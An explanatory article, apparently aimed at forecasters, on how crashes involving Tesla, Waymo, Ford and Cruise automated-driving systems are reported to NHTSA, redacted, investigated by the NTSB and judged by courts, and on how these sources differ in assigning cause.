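Whether Tesla broke the rules depends on when it had notice of a crash. If its systems failed to flag the crash and no one complained, Tesla may have reported it on time, even months after the event. If an owner's complaint had been in its files all that time, the report was late. It is less clear how the rule applies if the car sent the data but Tesla's software did not recognise the crash. NHTSA (2026), in a later defect investigation, describes a fatal Tesla crash on 28 November 2023 that the company reported seven months later, on 27 June 2024. A count of 2023's fatal crashes taken in spring 2024 would therefore have been too low, though the two dates alone don't show whether Tesla missed its deadline.

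In a letter dated 25 September 2025 (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*), NHTSA asked Tesla for the date it first had notice of each crash. NHTSA had also received allegations that Tesla's reports left out some crashes in consumers' claims, and it asked for a list of every such crash since August 2021. It suspected that faulty communication modules in some cars might have contributed to the delays in Tesla's reporting.

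On 10 October NHTSA sent a revised letter that dropped the request for the full list. The agency instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its telematics doesn't support, and why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the company blamed on a drunk driver. NHTSA also asked Tesla to explain some of the sources it had given for the late reports, including "Data Privacy Request", "Employee Verbal Notification" and "NTSB". These labels suggest that Tesla learned of at least some crashes as haphazardly as Ford did.

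The revised letter gave Tesla until 21 November 2025 to reply. Tesla has since asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its submission confidential permanently. If NHTSA agrees and those parts include the dates when Tesla received notice of the crashes, outsiders won't be able to tell how much of the delay came from failing to detect crashes and how much from failing to report them.

A batch of old reports can upset a forecast of how many reports will be filed in a given month, because that month's count suddenly jumps. It can also upset a forecast of how many crashes will happen in a given period, because the total for that period rises after the question has resolved. The 123 reports equal about 5% of Tesla's total through 2025, which could easily change the answer to a question whose threshold is close to the actual count.

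### Driverless fleets and private cars

A robotaxi operator has fewer ways to miss a crash. It needs to know where each car is to send it to passengers, and it has to recover any car that can't drive on. It does not need an owner's consent to collect data, and it can usually assume that the automation was driving. It would be very unlikely to first learn of a fatal collision from an internet forum, but it could still overlook a light scrape, or a crash between two other vehicles after its own car braked suddenly.

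Tesla has both a robotaxi fleet and millions of private cars on the road. Electrek (2026) found at least 14 incidents in NHTSA's data involving Tesla's Austin robotaxis from the service's launch in June 2025 to February 2026. Comparing that number with the reports from Tesla's private cars would mean little, because the order covers more minor crashes for robotaxis, the robotaxi operator is more likely to detect a crash, and NHTSA's data give no mileage for either fleet.

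### How better detection can make a fleet look more dangerous

Suppose two fleets of Level 2 cars drive the same distance and each has 100 reportable crashes in a year. The first fleet's cars transmit data from 72 of their crashes. Complaints, claims, police and news reveal a quarter of the other 28, or 7 more, so the manufacturer reports 79. The second fleet's cars transmit nothing, and the same sources reveal a quarter of all 100 crashes, so its manufacturer reports 25. By these counts, the first fleet looks more than three times as dangerous, although both fleets crash equally often.

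Suppose cars transmit a share *t* of crashes, and another route reveals each remaining crash with probability *c*. The manufacturer then learns of a share *t* + (1 − *t*)*c* of all crashes. This share equals the recording probability, q, when every crash the manufacturer learns of reaches the public data before the deadline. For the first fleet, it is 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.25 = 0.79.

If the second manufacturer installed equally good telematics, its reports would rise from 25 to 79 a year even if it had no more crashes. The NTSB's recommendation on automatic notification would similarly raise reports across the industry, but more gradually. Anyone who expects NHTSA to adopt the recommendation should therefore raise their forecasts of reported Level 2 crashes, even if they expect the systems to become safer.

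Better detection doesn't explain all of Tesla's lead in crash reports. Without telematics reports, Tesla still has about 415, compared with roughly 330 from all other manufacturers combined. This fits NHTSA's view that telematics doesn't fully account for the difference. Tesla's drivers may use Level 2 for more miles, its crashes may attract more complaints and publicity, or its cars may crash more often per mile with the system on.

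To choose between these explanations, forecasters would need to know how many miles each manufacturer's cars drive with the system on. In 2017, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA make manufacturers report those miles. The NTSB closed that recommendation in 2026, rating NHTSA's response unacceptable, and the recommendation that replaced it doesn't include mileage.

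## How investigators and courts assign cause

Crash reports filed under the General Order do not determine what caused the crash. A forecaster has to get the cause from a police report, an NTSB finding, an NHTSA defect investigation or a court verdict. These can disagree about the same crash without anyone having made a mistake, because each is meant to answer a different question.

| Document | Question it answers | Standard of proof |
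|---|---|---|
| Police crash report | What happened, and did anyone break the law? | The officer's judgement, though prosecutors must prove any crime beyond reasonable doubt |
| NTSB probable cause | Why did it happen, and what could prevent a repeat? | A vote by Board members on what the evidence makes probable, with no legal burden of proof |
| NHTSA defect investigation | Does a group of vehicles have a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk? | No fixed standard if the company agrees to a recall; if it refuses, the government must prove the defect in court |
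| Civil verdict | Is the defendant legally responsible for the loss, and for how much of it? | More likely than not |

Police and criminal lawyers also use the phrase "probable cause", but they mean reasonable grounds for an arrest or a search.

### How the NTSB reaches a probable cause

The NTSB chooses which highway cases to investigate. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), it can investigate a transport accident it judges catastrophic or part of a recurring problem, and the director of its highway safety office can order the investigation. The Board investigated the two BlueCruise crashes, which killed three people, but it also investigated a Waymo robotaxi that drove past a stopped school bus and hit nothing. Severity alone is therefore a poor predictor of which incidents will get a finding.

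Investigators collect evidence at the scene and elsewhere, including maintenance records and interviews. If the event turns out to be a crime, the police or the FBI take the lead, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*.

The Board also needs technical help, often from the company whose product it is investigating, as it did from Ford in the BlueCruise cases. Under its party system, it invites organisations with useful expertise to join an investigation as *parties*. NTSB's *The Party System* sets out the limits on their role. Party members report to the NTSB, and nobody in a legal or litigation job can take part. The head of each investigative group writes a factual report, the parties check its accuracy, and the NTSB places it in a public file called the *docket*. The parties have no role in analysing the evidence or writing the final report, but they can propose a cause in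 a submission that also goes into the docket. Forecasters can use a company's submission to see which parts of the story the company disputes.

The public usually first sees a preliminary report from the NTSB, which gives the early facts but no cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expected the Board to publish a preliminary report within 30 days and a final report in 12 to 24 months. The Board can also hold a hearing with witnesses before it opens the docket (NTSB, 2022). Finally, its members meet in public and vote on the findings, the probable cause and any safety recommendations.

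The Board's members met to consider the BlueCruise crashes of February and March 2024 about 25 months later, on 31 March 2026. A forecasting question with a deadline two years after either crash would have closed a few weeks before that meeting.

The Board does not try to determine anyone's "rights, liabilities, or blame", according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 49. Transportation § 49.831.4 Nature of investigation*. Federal law keeps the Board's final report out of evidence in lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use its investigators' factual reports. A jury may therefore disagree with the Board without hearing its conclusion.

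### Driver first, design second

A probable cause statement usually begins with the main cause and then lists contributing factors. For the Philadelphia crash, NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* begins with the driver's failure to respond to the stationary vehicles ahead. The Board blamed this on the effects of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and on distraction, probably by a phone. It traced the distraction to the driver's overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. The first contributing factor is the driver's speed, about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. The last is Ford's failure to properly integrate its speed-management system with BlueCruise, which let the car travel that fast in hands-free mode. The finding on the San Antonio crash also puts the driver first.

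In the opening words of its probable cause statement, the Board attributed the Philadelphia crash to an impaired driver, which is true but incomplete. The statement also mentions BlueCruise twice, as the system the driver relied on too much and as the system that allowed the car's speed. Neither mention covers the most obvious failure, that the car drove into stationary traffic without braking. The Board addressed braking in its recommendations, asking Ford to require that automatic emergency braking be engaged whenever BlueCruise is in use. The probable cause statement therefore couldn't settle a question about whether BlueCruise "failed to detect" a vehicle.

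The Board had used a similar order in 2019, when it ruled on the death of Elaine Herzberg. An Uber test car hit Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. Uber's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. Even so, the Board ruled that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced them to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The Board did not mention a software fault in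 its statement of probable cause.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminally charging Uber. Only the operator faced criminal charges, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

This order makes sense when a human's job is to catch the software's mistakes, because any crash means the human failed to catch one. But it is a poor guide to what the Board thinks should change, since all six of its new recommendations after the BlueCruise crashes went to Ford, NHTSA or the Department of Transportation.

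### When the first account is wrong

Police can give an account of a crash within hours, long before anyone has read the car's data. On 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S hit a tree and caught fire in Spring, Texas, killing both men inside. A local constable told reporters that nobody had been in the driver's seat, and news outlets around the world reported a driverless crash.

NTSB investigators found home-security video of the owner getting into the driver's seat. They also found that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was unavailable on that stretch of road. In 2023 the Board concluded that the owner had been driving. It attributed the crash to excessive speed and loss of control, caused by alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines.

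A question that relied on news reports from the week after the crash could have resolved Yes for a driverless crash that never happened.

### How NHTSA looks for a defect

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks for problems shared by a group of vehicles, though a single incident can prompt it to start. In a *preliminary evaluation*, it tries to find out how large the problem is, mainly by demanding information from the company. If still concerned, it can move to an *engineering analysis*, a more detailed technical study. The company can decide on a recall at any stage, and a software recall may require only an update. If problems continue after a recall, NHTSA can open a *recall query* to check whether the remedy was adequate.

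NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot went through every stage. The agency opened it in August 2021 and began the engineering analysis in June 2022. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. NHTSA closed the investigation the following April and simultaneously opened a recall query, partly because it knew of crashes in cars that had received the recall update.

A vehicle can be legally defective even when human error contributes to its failures. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a federal appeals court held that a significant number of failures in normal operation can establish a defect, even if the government doesn't identify the engineering fault behind them. Failures caused by foreseeable misuse can count toward that number. The NTSB can therefore name a driver's overreliance on automation as the probable cause of a crash, and NHTSA can use the same overreliance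 as part of its case for a defect.

### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped for such a bus in Atlanta. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued along the other side. The General Order did not require Waymo to report the incident because there was no crash, and NHTSA learned of it from the media. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only that incident, but NHTSA thought it likely that there had been earlier ones because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

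The order worked differently when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, when the agency opened an evaluation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

NHTSA was right to suspect more school-bus incidents. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 by late November, and in one a student was still in the road. Koopman points out that so many reports come from Austin mainly because its buses carry cameras to catch drivers who pass them, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses. According to The Robot Report, the district said five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo had assured it of a software fix. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while students were travelling to and from school. On 24 November,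 the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so, whether it had fixed the software, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

Waymo announced a recall on 5 December over its vehicles illegally passing stopped school buses. It said the updates it had finished installing by 17 November had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). It also refused to suspend service around schools (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

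Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. With the new release, the software in a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that the car was in the way, and the car would drive on. Waymo identified the problem in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Some of the five late incidents in Austin may therefore have involved cars that had not yet received the update.

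Waymo knew of no collisions and 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November. The recall required no further repairs because Waymo owned every car and had already updated them all.

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes how one did so in Austin at about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026. A bus had stopped to pick up students, with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the software but doesn't drive the car. After a fourth car had passed, the assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, replied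 "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed.

The NTSB is investigating this and similar incidents in Austin, including one two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route. Waymo and the school district are parties to the investigation. The NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its preliminary report on 3 March. Koopman's estimate implies a final report in 2027 or early 2028.

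On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first evaluation with a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA is investigating whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

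NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the filing. The 12 citations in Waymo's recall report all predate 17 November 2025. If NHTSA counted those 12 incidents, a majority would require at least 13 later ones, for a total of at least 25.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports this reply. The reply doesn't contradict NHTSA, because a car can pass a bus without a camera or a police officer recording it, and schools were closed for the summer during part of that period. NHTSA also uses a much broader category than citations. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo about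 every alleged case of a car passing a bus that was loading, unloading or preparing to load.

The same letter asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, a number needed to calculate the rate of violations. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars committed these violations perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, while Waymo has maintained that its cars did better than humans. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without the number of encounters. Doing better than human drivers is a low standard, though, since five of them passed the same bus on the morning of 12 January.

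### Software defect and human error

The autumn violations and the January one would have looked alike to a bystander, because in each case a Waymo car slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on too soon. But they had different causes: by Waymo's account, the autumn violations came from a software fault, while in January a person gave the software a wrong answer. The November update could have completely fixed the original fault without preventing the January incident, so continued violations alone don't prove that the update failed.

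"Human error" only partly explains the January incident. Waymo had built a system in which a car could pass a bus with its stop arms out because one assistant answered "No". Waymo also chose what to ask the assistant, what to show them and whether the software should check the answer against the car's sensors. The autumn fault had human causes too, since engineers wrote the August release and Waymo approved it for use on the road.

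People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether the AI system was to blame, because they may define the system differently. NHTSA's letter defined it broadly to include related systems "on or off the vehicle" that contribute to the automated driving, which covers the remote-assistance software and arguably the assistant. If the system is only the software in the car, the assistant's answer was an outside cause. The NTSB will probably name both the answer and Waymo's reliance on it, but which it will put first is much harder to predict.

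### A jury's percentages

A jury can put numbers on responsibility, which neither the NTSB nor NHTSA does. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

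The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate and that it should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one, monitored drivers with a camera, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. Tesla maintained that McGee was the sole cause. McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely, but the judge, Beth Bloom, ruled before the trial that this did not automatically make him solely responsible. She noted his testimony that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

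In August 2025, the jury found McGee, who was not a defendant, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reported. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury also ordered it to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

The 33% is the share of legal fault that the jury assigned to Tesla, not the probability that Autopilot caused the crash, and its effect depends on who is suing. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing. The same division of fault could therefore produce a large award in one case and none in another, and a forecasting question about whether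 a court orders Tesla to pay would resolve differently in each.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict, as did several business groups in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, and its latest entry is the July brief.

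The business groups' best point is that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode part of the system. Their argument that the missing features were not standard in 2019 is less convincing, because General Motors had offered a system with a driver-facing camera and a restriction to mapped highways since 2017, although few cars had it. They also argue that the plaintiffs identified no car of that time that would have prevented the crash. The court could overturn the finding of liability long after a forecasting question about the verdict has resolved Yes.

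### Three wordings applied to the cases

The table applies three possible question wordings to these cases. "Caused by" means the source names the automation as the main cause, and "contributed to by" means the source names it as a cause or factor of any size. Both wordings include the system's design. "While engaged" requires only that the system was on, so it is the easiest to resolve, but it also counts crashes in which the automation did nothing wrong.

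| Case and source | Caused by automation? | Contributed to by automation? | While automation was engaged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueCruise, Philadelphia, 2024 (NTSB) | No, the driver comes first | Yes, through Ford's speed-management design | Yes |
| Waymo school-bus violations covered by the recall, autumn 2025 (Waymo's recall report) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waymo school-bus violation, 12 January 2026 (NTSB) | Undecided | Undecided | Yes |
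| Uber, Tempe, 2018 (NTSB) | No, the safety operator comes first | Arguable, because the Board named Uber's safety management but not its software | Yes |
| Tesla, Spring, 2021 (NTSB) | No | No | No, Autosteer was unavailable on that road |
| Tesla, Key Largo, 2019 (jury, under appeal) | No, Tesla's share was 33% | Yes | Yes, although the driver was overriding its speed control |

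## What companies publish, redact and leave out

Most crashes never reach the NTSB or a jury, so the company's own account is usually the only description of what the automation did. In NHTSA's data, this account is the *narrative*, a few sentences or paragraphs about the crash. The company can ask NHTSA to withhold it from the public.

### What a company can black out

According to NHTSA, a company can claim three of the published fields as *confidential business information*: the narrative, the version of the automation system, and whether the car was within its *operational design domain*, the conditions for which the maker designed the system. Once a company files a proper request, NHTSA withholds the field until its chief counsel rules on the claim, so even a weak claim can hide a narrative until the ruling. NHTSA separately removes personal information, such as the last six digits of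 the vehicle's identification number.

Outsiders can still see the make and model, the city, the month, the type of road, what the car hit, the car's speed before the crash and how badly anyone was hurt. They can count a manufacturer's reports of fatal crashes, but they can't tell from a redacted report whether the car or another driver ran a red light.

Tesla redacts the narrative in 99.9% of its Level 2 reports, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, a running investigation by Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles. The October 2026 update put Tesla's total at nearly 4,000 crashes, which would leave about four readable narratives. Electrek found that GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none of theirs. Electrek campaigns for Tesla to stop redacting, but anyone can repeat the count because NHTSA's files mark each redaction. A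 proper check has to include the archive of reports from before 16 June 2025 and use only the latest version of each report, since a company can remove a redaction in a later version.

Electrek's total is much higher than the 2,439 Tesla reports that the NTSB counted up to December 2025. Reports filed since then could account for most of the difference. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post critical of Tesla, counts 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with air bag deployments in the first nine months of 2026, compared with about 350 a year earlier. Adding the 950 to the NTSB's figure gives about 3,400, without counting 2026 crashes in which no air bag deployed. Some of the remaining difference may come from counting updates as separate reports.

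### Tesla's robotaxi reports

For most of a year, Tesla was the only ADS operator to redact every narrative in its robotaxi crash reports, while Waymo, Zoox and the others published theirs. In spring 2026 it filed new versions of all 17 reports with the narratives included, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. The crashes all happened in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, with a safety monitor in the car. The narratives fall roughly into the following groups.

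| What happened, by Tesla's account | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla, which was stationary in six cases | 8 |
| The software drove into a fixed or parked object, such as a chain or a pole | 5 |
| A remote operator took over and drove into a fence or barricade | 2 |
| A tyre punctured on uneven pavement and then touched a kerb | 1 |
| A dog ran into the car | 1 |

Electrek concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes. Going by Tesla's account, that is true even if the remote operators count as part of the system, but it is then only a slim majority.

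Before Tesla released the narratives, outsiders had little more than the crash count. In February, Fortune (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 crashes and got one crash every 57,000 miles. It compared this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for the average driver, which made the robotaxis look four times worse. But the General Order counts events that few drivers would call a collision, such as a pedicab clipping a mirror while the Tesla waited at a red light. The narratives show that Fortune's comparison couldn't settle whether the robotaxis were more dangerous than human drivers, though they don't show that the robotaxis were safer.

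Tesla has kept publishing robotaxi narratives since then. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) quotes one about a car that needed remote help to leave a dead-end road in May. The car ended up on a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph, and Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, gives the same speed. The crash was Tesla's third reported under remote control but the first that the company recorded as remote operation in the form's driver field, so a search of that field alone would have missed the other two. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September 2026 narrative in which a robotaxi hit a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph and a passenger said they had sought medical care.

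In November, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) relayed a count of eight crashes involving Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi in its first two months of service. Forecasters would need to read the crash narratives before using that count.

### Matching redacted reports to the news

Reports on Tesla's private cars remain redacted, so Electrek has been trying to work out which crashes they describe. It takes a report of a fatal crash from NHTSA's data and looks for a news story about one in the same city and month, involving the same kind of vehicle. Tesla logs the time of each crash in UTC, so Electrek converts it to local time and compares it with the time police gave. It then checks that no other crash that month fits.

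In Moraine, Ohio, for example, a vehicle killed a motorcyclist at an intersection at about 8:15 pm, according to police. News outlets described the vehicle only as "a sedan". Tesla reported a fatal crash between a Model X and a motorcycle in Moraine at 00:09 UTC, which is 8:09 pm the previous evening in Ohio. Electrek found no other fatal motorcycle crash in Moraine that month.

By 15 October 2026 Electrek had matched nine crashes. Public accounts of all nine had left out any mention of driver assistance.

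| Place | Public account | Tesla's report to NHTSA |
|---|---|---|
| Clute, Texas | Car left the road and hit a park pool; police suggested a medical episode | System on, 104 mph |
| Lake Mary, Florida | Lorry hit a car that had stopped in a motorway lane for no known reason | System on, 0 mph |
| Mesa, Arizona | Another vehicle hit a car that had stopped on a motorway at 3 am | System on, 0 mph |
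| Batavia, Illinois | Car turning left struck a pickup | System on |
| Moraine, Ohio | "A sedan" struck a motorcyclist | System on, Model X |
| Buena Vista Township, New Jersey | Tesla failed to stop at a stop sign | System on, 4 mph |
| Vinemont, Alabama | Car left the road, hit two trees and caught fire | System on, 55 mph |
| Pattonsburg, Missouri | Car veered off an interstate into a guardrail | System on, 73 mph |
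| Vineland, New Jersey | Driver lost control and crossed the median | System on |

In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more matches on 18 November, which would bring the total to 12.

The matches are probably right, though some are stronger than others. If Moraine had a second fatal crash between a Model X and a motorcycle that month, the chance of it falling within ten minutes of the logged time would be about 1 in 72. The Pattonsburg match is weaker because Electrek compared the logged time, about 3 pm, with the time when troopers were working at the scene, which could be well after the crash. Electrek also relied on finding no other fatal Tesla crash on that stretch of road that month, and a search of news stories can miss one. Time zones could also cause errors. A crash at 8:09 pm in Ohio on 31 July happens on 1 August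 in UTC, so a search by month could miss the right report or turn up a wrong one.

Even a correct match doesn't show what the automation did. "System on" means only that the system was on at some point in the order's 30-second window. In a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance system (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). It is also unclear why the two cars stopped on motorways. The software may have braked without cause, or it may have stopped them because the driver was no longer responding, as driver-assistance systems can do.

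Tesla redacts the software version, so the public file can't confirm which system was on in the Batavia and Buena Vista crashes. Electrek suggests it was FSD, because the cars were turning or dealing with a stop sign, which Tesla's basic Autopilot is not meant to handle. That is a reasonable guess, but it goes further than the evidence. Electrek acknowledges this limit in its account of the Clute crash.

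The 12 matches also don't indicate how often driver assistance is involved in fatal crashes. The method needs a local news story that gives the time of the crash. It works best in small towns, where two similar deaths rarely happen in the same month, and would work poorly in cities like Houston or Los Angeles.

The project is more useful for showing how much the resolution source matters. NHTSA's data included all nine crashes in the table, with the system recorded as on. A database that relied on the original news stories would have included none of them as AI incidents. Electrek chose these crashes partly because the news had missed the automation, so the gap between the two sources must be smaller across all fatal crashes.

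The Vineland crash also shows the effect of reporting delay. Electrek saw the crash in the news and noticed that it was missing from the federal data. The crash appeared in NHTSA's next release, and Lambert (2026) then reported the match in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*.

### Why Tesla redacts, and what a court decided

Tesla argues that competitors could learn from its reports. In a December 2025 letter about an NHTSA investigation, it told the agency that its submission might reveal how it finds and examines incidents, how it learns from vehicle data and how its software works. When *The Washington Post* sued NHTSA for fuller crash data under the Freedom of Information Act, Tesla argued that rivals could use the data to judge each version of its software and perhaps count the crashes linked to each system, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying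 to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. The Drive reports that Tesla warned of "financial and economic harm".

On 25 March 2026 the court mostly accepted this for the two most informative fields, ruling that NHTSA had properly withheld Tesla's software versions and narratives, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026). The court noted that NHTSA had routinely granted Tesla's confidentiality requests, so Tesla had reason to rely on that confidentiality. The *Post* had argued that Tesla owners can already see some of the data in their cars or phone apps, but the court held that this did not make the combined data public.

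NHTSA lost on other points. The court found that the agency had not justified withholding other manufacturers' information. It also found that NHTSA had not shown that releasing Tesla's operational design domain field would cause harm, as Mealey's' *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) confirms, but it left that question open. Electrek still listed the field as redacted in October. The judge wanted more information before deciding whether NHTSA could withhold addresses and coordinates to protect privacy. Publishing them would make matching reports to news stories much easier and far less error-prone.

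Tesla's argument for secrecy is plausible for software versions, because a rival could use them to see whether crashes fell after an update. Regulators, buyers and forecasters would like to know this too, though. The argument is weaker for narratives, because other large manufacturers publish theirs and Tesla published all 17 from its robotaxis within about two months of winning the right to keep its narratives secret.

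Redaction can also extend to what NHTSA learns later. When the agency asked Tesla for data on eight crashes reported under the General Order, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) sought to keep the marked parts of its answer confidential too. Forecasters may therefore not learn what happened in a redacted crash, even if NHTSA investigates it.

### What Cruise left out in 2023

A company can publish a narrative of an incident and still leave out the most important part. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for an impact from the side, and the robotaxi then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

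Cruise staff met regulators the next day. By then more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated the company's conduct for Cruise and GM. The firm found that staff had meant to rely on the full video to show regulators the dragging. Connection problems interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it only the footage up to the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written crash report to NHTSA.

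The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and it agreed to pay another $500,000. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, very little for a company on which GM had spent billions. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

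The omission changed the apparent cause of the crash. It did not affect the number of crashes in NHTSA's data, because Cruise did report the crash. In mid-October 2023, the public record described a human driver who hit a woman and a robotaxi that braked hard. Someone who had to decide then whether a robotaxi's own manoeuvre had injured a pedestrian would have found support for No, although the correct answer was Yes.

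The case probably made other operators more careful, because it showed that an incomplete report can lead to a criminal charge. But the truth came out because there was a video and several agencies compared what they had seen. Most minor crashes get much less scrutiny, so the company's account of them is likely to go unchallenged.

### The safety reports of Waymo and Tesla

Waymo and Tesla also publish safety statistics that compare their systems with human drivers, but the two companies calculate them very differently. These statistics are tempting resolution sources because they give a single number, such as a percentage reduction in crashes.

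| | Waymo, driverless cars | Tesla, private cars using FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Crashes reported under the General Order, sorted by outcome, such as any injury or an air bag deployment | "Major collisions", mainly those that set off an air bag or other restraint |
| Miles | Miles with nobody at the wheel | Miles with FSD on and a driver supervising |
| Human benchmark | Police-reported crashes in the areas where Waymo operates, adjusted for road type | A national sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing |
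| Data to download | List of crashes, and mileage by area | No crash list or independently auditable mileage |
| Outside review | Journals have reviewed the method and some results | No independent check of the mileage |

The biggest difference is that Waymo's figures cover software driving alone, while Tesla's cover software and a human driving together. If FSD starts to turn into oncoming traffic and the driver grabs the wheel in time, Tesla's figures still count those miles as safe. That makes sense as a measure of how safe supervised driving is, but it is weak evidence of how FSD would perform without a driver. Drivers may also switch FSD off in heavy rain or confusing roadworks, so the hardest miles are counted as human driving in the comparison.

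Senator Markey's office (2026) objected in a letter to NHTSA that Tesla counts its own crashes by air bag deployments but compares them with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category. If Tesla's cars and all other cars each had ten tow-away crashes per ten million miles, and six of the ten set off an air bag in both groups, comparing Tesla's six with the other group's ten would show 40% fewer crashes for Tesla even though the cars were equally safe.

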